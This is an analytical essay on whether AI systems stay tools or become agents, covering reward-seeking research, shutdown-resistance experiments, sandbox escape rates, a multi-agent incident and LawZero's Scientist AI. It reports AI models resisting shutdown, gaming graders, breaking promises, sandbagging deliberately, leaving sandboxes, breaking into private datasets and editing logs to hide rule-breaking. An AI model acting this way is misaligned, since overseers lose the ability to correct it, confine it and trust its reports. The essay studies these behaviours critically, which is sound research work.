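Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and an agent that does so is a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, and the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of any group inside it:

```
best score among all agents  ≥  best score among all tools
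```

The essay attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, so that it stops acting in those cases. It also needs to run long enough to make up for what it loses while experimenting. Say a tool earns a company 10 a day. An agent earns 6 a day for 20 days while it experiments, and 11 a day from then on. It is 80 behind after 20 days and then gains 1 a day, so it doesn't catch up until day 100. For a job that lasts two months, the company should use the tool.

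Someone could also accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system are equally intelligent, as Gwern acknowledges, since the inequality allows a tie. The inequality also concerns the best agent that could exist, but developers have to choose among the agents they know how to build, and the larger set contains the worst systems as well as the best.

The proof is weakest on safety. If the score counts harm as well as profit, the inequality still holds, because the set includes an agent that doesn't act whenever acting would be dangerous. But nobody knows how to pick out that agent reliably. People can restrain a tool by leaving out the software that acts, but they have to trust that an agent has learned restraint, which Bengio and colleagues doubt anyone can yet guarantee.

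### How much comes from prediction

In his reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak said he thought that tools and agents would specialise, with most of the intelligence coming from very large models trained to predict a fixed body of data. He considered this kind of training hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He compared the predictor inside GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, to a forklift. By his account, the predictor took 99.9% of the training computation, and a light adapter then turned it into a useful chatbot. He did not deny that people would build agents or that agents would be useful, and he did not insist on keeping a person in every loop.

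If that is right, it considerably helps the case for stages. Most of a system's capability would be in a part that has learned only to predict. Developers could study that part for as long as they liked before adding a thin layer to make it act, and they could remove the layer if something went wrong.

The proportions have changed since he wrote. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and developers have since put much more computing into such training. Such a model can also learn to spend longer on harder problems, which is one of the choices Gwern listed in 2016.

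A weaker version of Barak's view still holds, because nothing has replaced the predictor as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a network that began by producing random text would almost never produce a correct proof. Gwern makes the same point about a robot arm that moves at random and never grips anything, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The share of computation spent on each stage doesn't show how much of the final ability comes from it, because a short period of trial and error may bring out a skill that the predictor would rarely have shown by itself.

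Models now get much more training on top of the pretrained predictor, which complicates plans for a tool stage. Tests of the predictor reveal less about the finished model than they did in the days of GPT-3.5, and developers can't simply remove the extra training as they could a scaffold. Reinforcement learning may also give a model goals that nobody specified, so it could become an agent without anyone deciding that it should.

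### Advice to build an agent

People may also turn a tool into an agent because the tool recommends it. Armstrong makes this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, such as money, energy and political influence, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

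The plan might be less explicit. It could involve copying the AI's software into another system, or a long series of steps that makes the tool an agent as a side effect. It could also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. A person would still carry out each step, but only as a clerk following orders.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and then stop would not go on to create an agent, since that would be disobedient. Armstrong replied that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another objection was that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps only compares roads. The argument applies only to a tool that considers a very wide range of plans and knows enough about its own abilities to include itself in them. Armstrong said that a toy case was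 easy to construct, and that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

A tool would only have to rank plans correctly to lead people to turn it into an agent, so Armstrong's claim that it would be "motivated" to make them do so seems badly worded. Drexler's remedy for manipulation, which is to score each plan by its value if followed, doesn't help here because "build an agent" can still rank first. The remedy is a real improvement in that it removes any incentive for the tool to hide what it is recommending, but the client may gladly accept the recommendation.

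In this open form, the argument now describes an ordinary situation. If a shop owner asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to handle 300 invoices a month, it may well answer that an agent could do it, and that may be good advice. The shop owner is unlikely to show the caution that Karnofsky expected of people, since they probably just want the invoices done.

### Several tools as one agent

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) mention in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a system made up entirely of specialised tools may acquire the properties of an agent. They don't develop the point, but a hypothetical online shop shows how it could happen.

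A shop uses three programs to price umbrellas. The first forecasts how many will sell at each price, the second ranks the prices by expected profit, and the third puts the top-ranked price on the website. The next day's sales go back to the first program as data. Each program does one narrow task, but together they select prices to maximize expected profit, carry out the choice and adjust to the result. If umbrellas sell well at a high price during storms, the shop will start charging more when it rains, even though nobody wrote a rule about rain.

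The shop has a tool again if a person reads the ranking and sets the price, but something close to an agent if that person approves the top price every morning without looking. An inspector who examined the three programs one at a time would pass all of them, which matters for Drexler's services model because it relies partly on limiting each service's task.

Gwern goes further and calls Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, a "secret agent". Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones that increase use and advertising. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic, and data about the traffic goes back into the program. Gwern's claim seems half right. As Karnofsky said, the part that ranks routes has no goal that depends on what drivers do. But Google's choice between versions does depend on what drivers do, and over the years it could favour a version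 that keeps people using the app over one that gets them home sooner. The agent here is the company together with its software, and the map is one component of it.

### What autonomy might be worth

The growth model that Sytsma built for the American research organisation RAND in 2025 puts a price on keeping to tools. Its two economies start out identical and produce goods from capital (K), technology (A) and labour:

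```
tools only:    output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65
agents:        output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + w × AI agents))^0.65
```

In the tool economy, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, so technology improves somewhat faster. In the other economy, agents also do research by themselves and take jobs in production, where each replaces between one and ten people. The number of agents grows as society buys more computing hardware and as the hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times over the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

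| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tools only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The gap averaged 3.8 percentage points a year across runs, with a median of 2.6. The tool economy came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by only about 0.1 point, when agents were inefficient and computing hardware was scarce.

Sytsma variously describes the gap in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times. The best figure is in the table of results, where the agent economy is 3.55 times as large on average. A minority of runs with explosive growth pull that average up. Compounding the two median growth rates for 20 years gives an agent economy about 1.65 times as large, which is probably a better guide to the typical run.

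These numbers measure how much the bottleneck would cost, but they aren't evidence that it exists. Sytsma acknowledges that the tool economy grows slowly because the model ties it to the human population. The model also assumes that agents substitute perfectly for people and, most importantly, that they are safe. It leaves out unemployment and political backlash. As Sytsma says, the result is an upper limit on what people would give up by keeping to tools.

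Even with those assumptions, caution costs less than one might expect. Sytsma calculated that, to make up for the output lost through 2045, the safety of the tool economy would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner who hardly minds risk, and 1.2 times to one who minds it a great deal. Avoiding human extinction would be worth more than that, but a small reduction in the risk of a lesser disaster might not be.

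In model runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth rose only slightly. The huge gains came where agents made up 90% or more. If the real economy behaved this way, the early steps of a plan to grant autonomy gradually would add little growth, and the temptation to skip ahead would be greatest just before the last steps. The pattern depends on how the model represents research, so it is a reason for concern about gradual plans more than a forecast that they will fail.

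### The prediction so far

Gwern predicted that people would systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion held eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. That still seems right. Language models reached the public as tools, and companies added the agent loop once the models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

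It is easier to measure how well agents work alone than how much people prefer them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional had delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent received the brief and the files, and trained human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

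In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, about 6 of the 240. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for the model of the same name. The next-best model in Anthropic's comparison scored 21.3%.

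Better models don't account for the whole rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents stronger scaffolds, over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work. This fits Gwern's view rather well, since more freedom to act and to check produced better results. But the scores compare whole systems under changing conditions, so they don't measure the growth of a single ability.

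In the autumn of 2025, an agent working alone was "considerably worse" at nearly all of this work, and a client would have been foolish to do without a person. At a success rate of 41.3%, the choice is harder. A client who gives an agent ten projects will get about four good results and six bad ones, and someone has to check which ones are good.

Machines are not yet reliable enough to do that sorting. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on work by the model GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9% of it, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A reviewer had to open the model in the proper software to see that the picture was fake.

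This may explain why agents spread first among programmers. Software, unlike an architect's plans, often comes with automatic tests, so a machine can do part of the review and the bottleneck shrinks without anyone giving up checking altogether. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

The index's score of 41.3% measures what agents could do, not how much work clients have stopped hiring people for, and it leaves out projects that require dealing with the client. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Some of that money may be paying people to direct agents and check their output. That would keep people involved for now, but clients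 have good reason to spend less on them.

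## How training can produce goals nobody specified

Training can also turn a system into an agent by making it act for the sake of some outcome, even if nobody adds a loop or removes an approval step. In an experiment published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, a program learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program ran past it to the end. The rewards were correct in every level it practised on, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

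Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in errors of this kind. They trained agents on one or more tasks in turn, using over 100 different training sequences, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The goals the agents pursued there depended on which features had stood out during training. Running to the right is a harmless goal, but it shows that a reward can fit several goals equally well and that the developer doesn't get to choose which one the agent learns.

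Language models learn in more complicated ways, and researchers have proposed several accounts of how they might acquire goals. Most of these accounts use words such as "seek" and "try". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 essay, Bengio uses such words as shorthand, the way people say that plants seek the sun. Bengio means only that these systems act as though they were still pursuing what earned reward in training. The argument doesn't require them to have experiences, and whether such a goal would be the system's own is a separate question.

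### Imitating people who have goals

People usually write for a reason. A buyer emails a supplier to get a lower price, and a patient emails a clinic to get an earlier appointment. A model that predicts the next words of these emails will do better if it infers what the writer wants, because that determines much of what comes next. If someone asks the model to write as the buyer, the same computation produces sentences that push for a lower price, and software connected to the model can send them.

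In that case a user supplied the goal, but a model can also pick up goals from human writing that no user asked for. Bengio points to self-preservation and control over one's circumstances, which are pervasive themes in what people write. A model that reads that a newer version will replace it may continue the text as a person in that position would. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified "implicit agency" and consider imitation one of its two main sources.

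If a behaviour comes from imitation, it should appear at least occasionally before reinforcement learning. It should also vary with the role the prompt assigns, so that a model cast as a loyal butler accepts replacement more readily than one cast as a rebellious robot. And it should include human quirks, such as objecting to a replacement that would do the job better. The explanation would be hard to defend if the behaviour never occurred before reinforcement learning but became common afterwards, or if it stayed the same whatever the role.

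The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model called Beam, provides some evidence about when a model's behaviours form. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers. The report cites recent industry reports that most of the behaviours that matter for safety are already in place by the end of that step. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour at that point did predict its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was. This suggests that models learn many of these behaviours by imitation before reinforcement learning, though some may come from the example answers rather than from pretraining.

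### Rewarding effects on a grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns the rewards, and it may be a person, a second model that predicts what people would approve of, or a program that runs tests. Training reinforces high-scoring outputs regardless of why they scored well.

Suppose a model in training is asked to repair a payroll program, and a grader runs tests on the result. The model can score well by repairing the program, or by working out what the tests check and satisfying those checks. If the tests are thorough, both approaches earn full marks. If the tests overlook part-time staff, the second approach earns full marks for less work, and if one test contains a mistake, the second approach scores higher. Over many such tasks, training will therefore favour any tendency to work out what the grader accepts. Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking.

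A system can learn a goal nobody specified even if all it can do is answer questions. A chatbot can learn to flatter, for example, because, as Bengio notes, text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. Its developers meant only to reward good answers, but it has learned Drexler's first rule for advice, under which the adviser takes the client's reaction into account.

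Beam's developers borrowed a formula from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour spreads in this kind of training. In slightly simplified notation:

```
growth in log-odds of the behaviour  ≈  2 × k × g × p × (1 − p)

p = share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour
g = how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives,
    in standard deviations
k = a constant for how fast this training recipe learns
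log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )
```

The formula follows from the training method, which has the model attempt the same task several times, compares the scores, and shifts the model towards attempts that beat the average. Attempts that show the behaviour beat the average by g × (1 − p), while the others fall short by g × p. Each kind of attempt counts in proportion to how common it is, so training produces a push of g × p × (1 − p) towards the behaviour and an equal push away from the alternatives, which together account for the factor of 2 in the formula.

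A behaviour therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. Solving the formula gives the time it needs to reach half of all attempts, in units chosen so that 2 × k × g equals 1:

```
starting in 10% of attempts:      13
starting in 1%:                  108
starting in 0.1%:              1,013
never occurring at the start:   never
```

Doubling the reward advantage would halve each of these times, but a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about eight or nine times longer. The two explanations therefore work together, because imitation may produce a few attempts in which the model flatters or cheats, and a careless grader then makes them more common by rewarding them. Beam's developers estimated the learning constant from a single run and found that the starting rate and the reward advantage together predicted later behaviour better than the starting rate alone. The formula applies to any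 behaviour, good or bad, and doesn't show whether a goal produces it.

Unlike the account based on imitation, the account based on graders predicts that a model's behaviour will change when its information about the grader changes, and that the change will be larger after more reinforcement learning. If new information about the grader made no difference, the model would probably be doing the task for some other reason, or repeating a trick it had learned by rote.

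### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its users want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers about the preferences of OpenAI's automatic grader and of the company's leadership. In one set, the grader favoured one style of code and the leadership favoured another, and a second set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code the two copies wrote.

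They chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither style was better. They included the leadership because a helpful model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. Setting the leadership's preference against the grader's makes that explanation much less likely. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, though it would have been easier, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and do what they think the tester wants.

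Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four groups of tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set users against the company's leadership, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about.

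The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a supervisor had the model promise not to use a certain editing tool. The model then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
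| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The other set, which said the grader valued honesty, did change its behaviour, even though those documents also said the leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to a regulator to succeed, showed a similar pattern. An auditor who saw only the 9% rate would think the model was fairly honest, without knowing that its honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader.

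The model's written reasoning does not fully reveal this tendency. In tests designed to expose it, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests of their code, after training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had a gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader on one coding-style choice, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

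These comparisons are good evidence about the models involved, but the rise during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result could mean the model hadn't learned from the documents. Still, the failure to reproduce the effect leaves open whether reinforcement learning usually makes models follow their graders or something about o3's training did.

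### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for working out why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computing over a more varied set of tasks will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

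Training across many environments can favour general strategies over tricks that work in only one. Suppose developers can run 10,000 rounds of training. If they run them all in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to improve. If they divide the rounds equally among 1,000 environments, each local trick has 10 chances, which may be too few for it to become common, since rare behaviours spread slowly at first. A general strategy such as "find out how this task is scored" can improve in all 10,000 rounds either way.

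The calculation assumes that what a model learns about grading in one environment carries over to the next. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. A commenter there suggested that reward-seeking is the easiest thing for a model to learn only if it transfers more readily than the model can learn skills specific to each environment. Another pointed out that arithmetic skills also transfer well, though nobody would call them reward-seeking.

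The second comment shows the limits of the prediction. Varied training favours general tendencies, including careful reasoning and doing what the user asked. Trying to please the grader earns more reward than trying to help the user only when the grader is wrong or when pleasing it takes less effort. Developers worried about reward-seeking should probably worry more about bad graders than about variety, though varied training also requires many more graders, and some of them will be bad.

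The prediction also doesn't specify what a trained model would pursue. Reward is one candidate, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that related motivations are at least about as plausible. It calls them "fitness-seeking" because they all centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists current examples, such as writing the expected answers into a program or playing down problems with finished work, and calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". That description seems fair. Current models often chase a score in one task, but this doesn't establish that they pursue any single thing across all their tasks.

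### A search inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a kind of search for network connections that score well. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would follow if the resulting network also searched, by considering possible actions, predicting their results, and choosing the best by some standard of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser.

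Training shapes that internal standard only through the network's behaviour. A robot might learn to leave buildings in which every exit has a green door. A network that plans routes to exits and a network that plans routes to green doors would score equally well in training. In a building with a green cupboard, the second network would plan an efficient route to the cupboard. It would also find a way round a locked corridor, whereas a program that had learned only a habit, such as running to the right, would get stuck.

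Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a network that had an objective extending beyond the current task and could detect that it was in training. Training would change this objective if the network scored poorly, so the network could protect the objective by scoring well. During training, it would look exactly like a network that had learned what the developers intended. Højmark's experiment wouldn't distinguish it from a network that simply follows graders, because both behave according to what the grader rewards.

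If this account is right, a model in unfamiliar surroundings will competently pursue the wrong outcome, including by methods it never practised. Researchers will also find some activity inside the network that ranks plans, and changing this activity will change what the model pursues. The account would look wrong for a particular model if that model's skills failed in new surroundings, or if its choices came from many separate habits with no common standard.

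The available evidence covers only part of this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, changing the internal activity associated with graders altered the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. So these networks contain information about graders that affects what they do, but they could be using it through a simple habit, without any search.

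Today's reasoning models also do much of their planning in text before they answer, and people can read at least some of that text. Hubinger and colleagues had instead pictured a search hidden in the network's internal calculations. Their general warning has held up better than that picture, since even the coin experiment shows that a good score isn't enough to tell what goal a system has learned.

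### Goals that follow from the task

Training may not need to produce a new goal. A system given one goal can work out that pursuing something else would help achieve it. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, avoids being switched off because it couldn't play chess if it were off. This can happen in a language model as long as training has favoured finishing tasks and the model can predict what would prevent it from finishing.

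If the instrumental account is right, a model should resist being shut down when that would leave its task unfinished, and should stop resisting once the task is complete. If the task were to install a replacement and then shut down, the model should cooperate. A model that was imitating people might still resist, since a person might be reluctant to go. Resistance with no task at stake would count against the instrumental account, and so would resistance that depended on details that don't affect whether the task gets done.

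Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran a test of this sort in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could alter the shutdown program. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, while others rarely or never resisted.

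The models were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow the shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The instrumental account does not easily explain this difference, because the shutdown prevents the same number of problems from being solved in both cases. A wish to survive explains it no better. Much of the behaviour probably comes from how training taught each model to weigh a standing instruction against an immediate task.

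The office-task experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also gives the instrumental account mixed support. The account predicts the extra shortcuts taken when the official procedure was blocked. But a system that weighed every action by its chance of success should also have taken more risks when told that success was critical, and being told this made no comparable difference.

### Whether agency needs selection

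A disagreement about whether agency comes with intelligence underlies these accounts. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that it doesn't. He described agency as a set of capabilities and expected them to arise only if training selects for them.

One of Ngo's examples is a system that earns rewards for solving mathematics problems. If it could only think during training, and could never seize more computers, its developers may have given it the goal of solving problems by thinking, rather than by any means available. People often have limited goals like this. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten cups to make sure that at least one arrives, but that doesn't usually occur to them. Ngo saw no reason why all of an AI system's goals couldn't be limited in this way, though he was unsure which kind of goal training would produce by default.

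The Beam formula fits Ngo's view, since it doesn't boost a behaviour that brings no advantage in reward. Results that Anthropic published in November 2026 also fit it. The company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to confine them, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, in 3.3%, and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. If this tendency rose with ability alone, Mythos 5.2 should have had a higher rate than Mythos 5.

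The rates don't show why the tendency fell. Anthropic may have trained the later models better. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that had learned to please graders would do well on a test it recognised. The figures are good evidence that more capable models don't have to misbehave more, but weaker evidence that the newer models would stay inside a real sandbox.

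Ngo's claim is encouraging for a tool stage. If agency needs selection, making a tool more knowledgeable won't by itself turn it into an agent, as Drexler also argued about translation programs. But the claim is not very reassuring about the models that companies now sell, because their developers do select for agency. Bengio describes "agentic training", in which a model learns to complete tasks in the outside world by using software and dealing with people. If developers reward a model for persistently finding ways past obstacles, it may also treat rules as obstacles.

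Ngo's argument is harder to make for imitation, because developers who train a network only to predict text are not trying to select for agency. But predicting people well involves keeping track of what they want. The main question is whether a system that can represent a scheming character will itself scheme. Bengio and colleagues think it needn't, since honestly predicting what an agent will do differs from choosing a prediction in order to influence events. To keep the two separate, they propose consequence-invariant training, in which no update or selection depends on what a deployed prediction causes. An ordinary language model has no such separation. The same text could serve as a forecast of what a character would do or, once a scaffold carries it out, as the action.

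### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of agents pursuing something nobody asked for happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI and METR later published accounts of it, and *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) summarised the events in BBC Science Focus. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but within a week 1,206 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They organised a way to cheat on their assigned tasks, and about 700 broke into private datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to look for information. Agents also tried to edit their activity logs to look as if they had followed the rules.

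Each of the four accounts can explain part of this. The agents had tasks to complete, and information from the datasets could help, so the break-in may have been an instrumental goal. The agents also edited the logs, as one would expect of models whose training had rewarded work that looked right to a grader. In a similar episode, which Højmark and colleagues take from an Anthropic report, a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The messages between the agents, who greeted their discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and called themselves "the swarm", read much like posts on a science fiction forum, which suggests imitation. An internal search with its own objective could produce all of this behavior, but nothing in the published summary requires that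 explanation.

Bengio hypothesises that the coordination occurred because agents with overlapping goals gain by communicating. He expects such behaviour to grow more severe as capabilities increase unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The sandbox results count against that forecast without the condition about training, but not against the forecast as he gives it, because Anthropic may have changed its training.

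The article's own figures don't support Santos Paulo's conclusion that the agents "would stop at nothing" to reach their goal. By its count, about 500 of the agents in the chatroom took no part in the break-in, though it's unclear whether they declined or never had the chance. The agents were also reading one another's messages, so 700 agents following a suggestion on a message board don't amount to 700 separate decisions to break the rules, and there may have been only a few.

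### How much rests on anecdotes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had objected to this kind of inference a year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the recordings and found that many of Nim's apparent sentences followed prompting by his teachers.

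Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming was repeating the ape researchers' errors by relying too much on anecdotes, attributing human traits to the systems too quickly, and lacking a theory of what counts as scheming. A transcript in which a model writes that it must deceive its supervisor is memorable, but the model may have produced a thousand dull transcripts for each one like it, and the researcher's prompt may have cued the response, as Nim's teachers cued his signs.

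Researchers have partly accepted this point. Apollo Research says it developed its framework partly because qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion of why traits spread. Højmark and colleagues label their published transcripts as cherry-picked and don't base their main result on them.

The objection does little to weaken that result. The experiment compares two copies of the same model that differ only in the documents they read, it includes conflicts that don't involve the grader, and the researchers first tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. The result also avoids the problem of human traits, because "this model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader" is a claim about cause and effect. But it doesn't support confident statements about models in general, since the only attempt so far to find the same rise in another model failed.

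The shutdown results are also reliable as measurements, because they come from repeated trials under varied instructions. Those variations make it hard to interpret the results as a drive to survive. Even "resistance" may be too strong a word when a model edits a file so that it can finish its mathematics problems. Anthropic's sandbox rates remain valid as a comparison between models on one test.

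The Hugging Face incident is a single anecdote, however many messages the agents sent, so it can't show which mechanism was at work or how often such incidents happen. But it doesn't have the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues found in many laboratory scenarios, where the researcher writes a story that invites the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve cybersecurity tasks, not to enter another company's private datasets. A developer deciding whether to give such agents internet access can take that into account without knowing what goal, if any, the agents had.

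## Scientist AI: a predictor first, an agent later

If ordinary training can give a model goals that nobody specified, developers who want to build a tool have to train it differently as well as leave out the loop that carries out its plans. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research institute in Montreal, in June 2025 to work out how. Its design, Scientist AI, is the most fully developed plan for building a tool first and an agent later.

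LawZero would begin with a predictor, a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It would then use the predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents, to estimate how much harm a proposed action might do and block it if the risk is too high. Finally, it would build an agent of its own by using the predictor to find actions that would achieve a goal safely.

The agent is a recent addition to the plan. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. It would help human scientists, check agents that other people built, and help researchers develop superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio described the agent in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, and conceded that he could have communicated this part of the plan better. He said he was extending the mathematics of the predictor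 to cover the agent.

The formal paper that LawZero released in July 2026 does not include that extension. The accompanying statement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic versions as a direction of the institute's current research. Writing in *AI Safety* in September, Lu and Bengio (2026) still described a predictor that checks actions proposed by a separate program. Readers can therefore examine the case for the predictor in detail, but Bengio's April account of the agent is only an outline.

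### Who said it, and whether it is true

An ordinary language model asked whether a factory's waste is safe will answer as a person might, which could mean a guess or a public relations line. LawZero would train the predictor on much the same text, but would first convert each passage into a record of who said it, where and when. A company's announcement would become "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go in as plain facts.

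The predictor then has to explain the records. It is also trained to estimate whether each claim it encounters is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other possible reasons for the claim, such as the speaker's interests or beliefs, and the predictor assigns each a probability. *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would start to repeat the claims, but the predictor should instead learn more about the people who make them.

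This design is LawZero's answer to the worry that models pick up human goals by imitation. If someone writes "I must not let them replace me", the predictor learns that a person wrote it and tries to infer why. That task does not require it to continue in the same voice.

The method has gaps. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. On history, psychology or what people want, nearly all the evidence is claims people have made, and they assume that facts will usually explain those claims better than anything else does. That assumption is reasonable for the shape of the Earth, where measurements can correct what people say, but less safe where everyone has copied the same mistake and nobody has measured anything.

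### What the predictor aims at

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given an initial view and the evidence. Suppose half the products of some kind are safe. Makers of safe products call them safe 95% of the time, and makers of dangerous ones do so 80% of the time. An independent test passes 90% of the safe products and 10% of the dangerous ones.

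```

chance the product is safe
before any evidence                              50%
after the company calls it safe                  54%
after it also passes the independent test        91%
```

The company's claim that its product is safe is weak evidence, because a company with a dangerous product would probably say the same. A thousand copies of its press release would be no stronger evidence than one.

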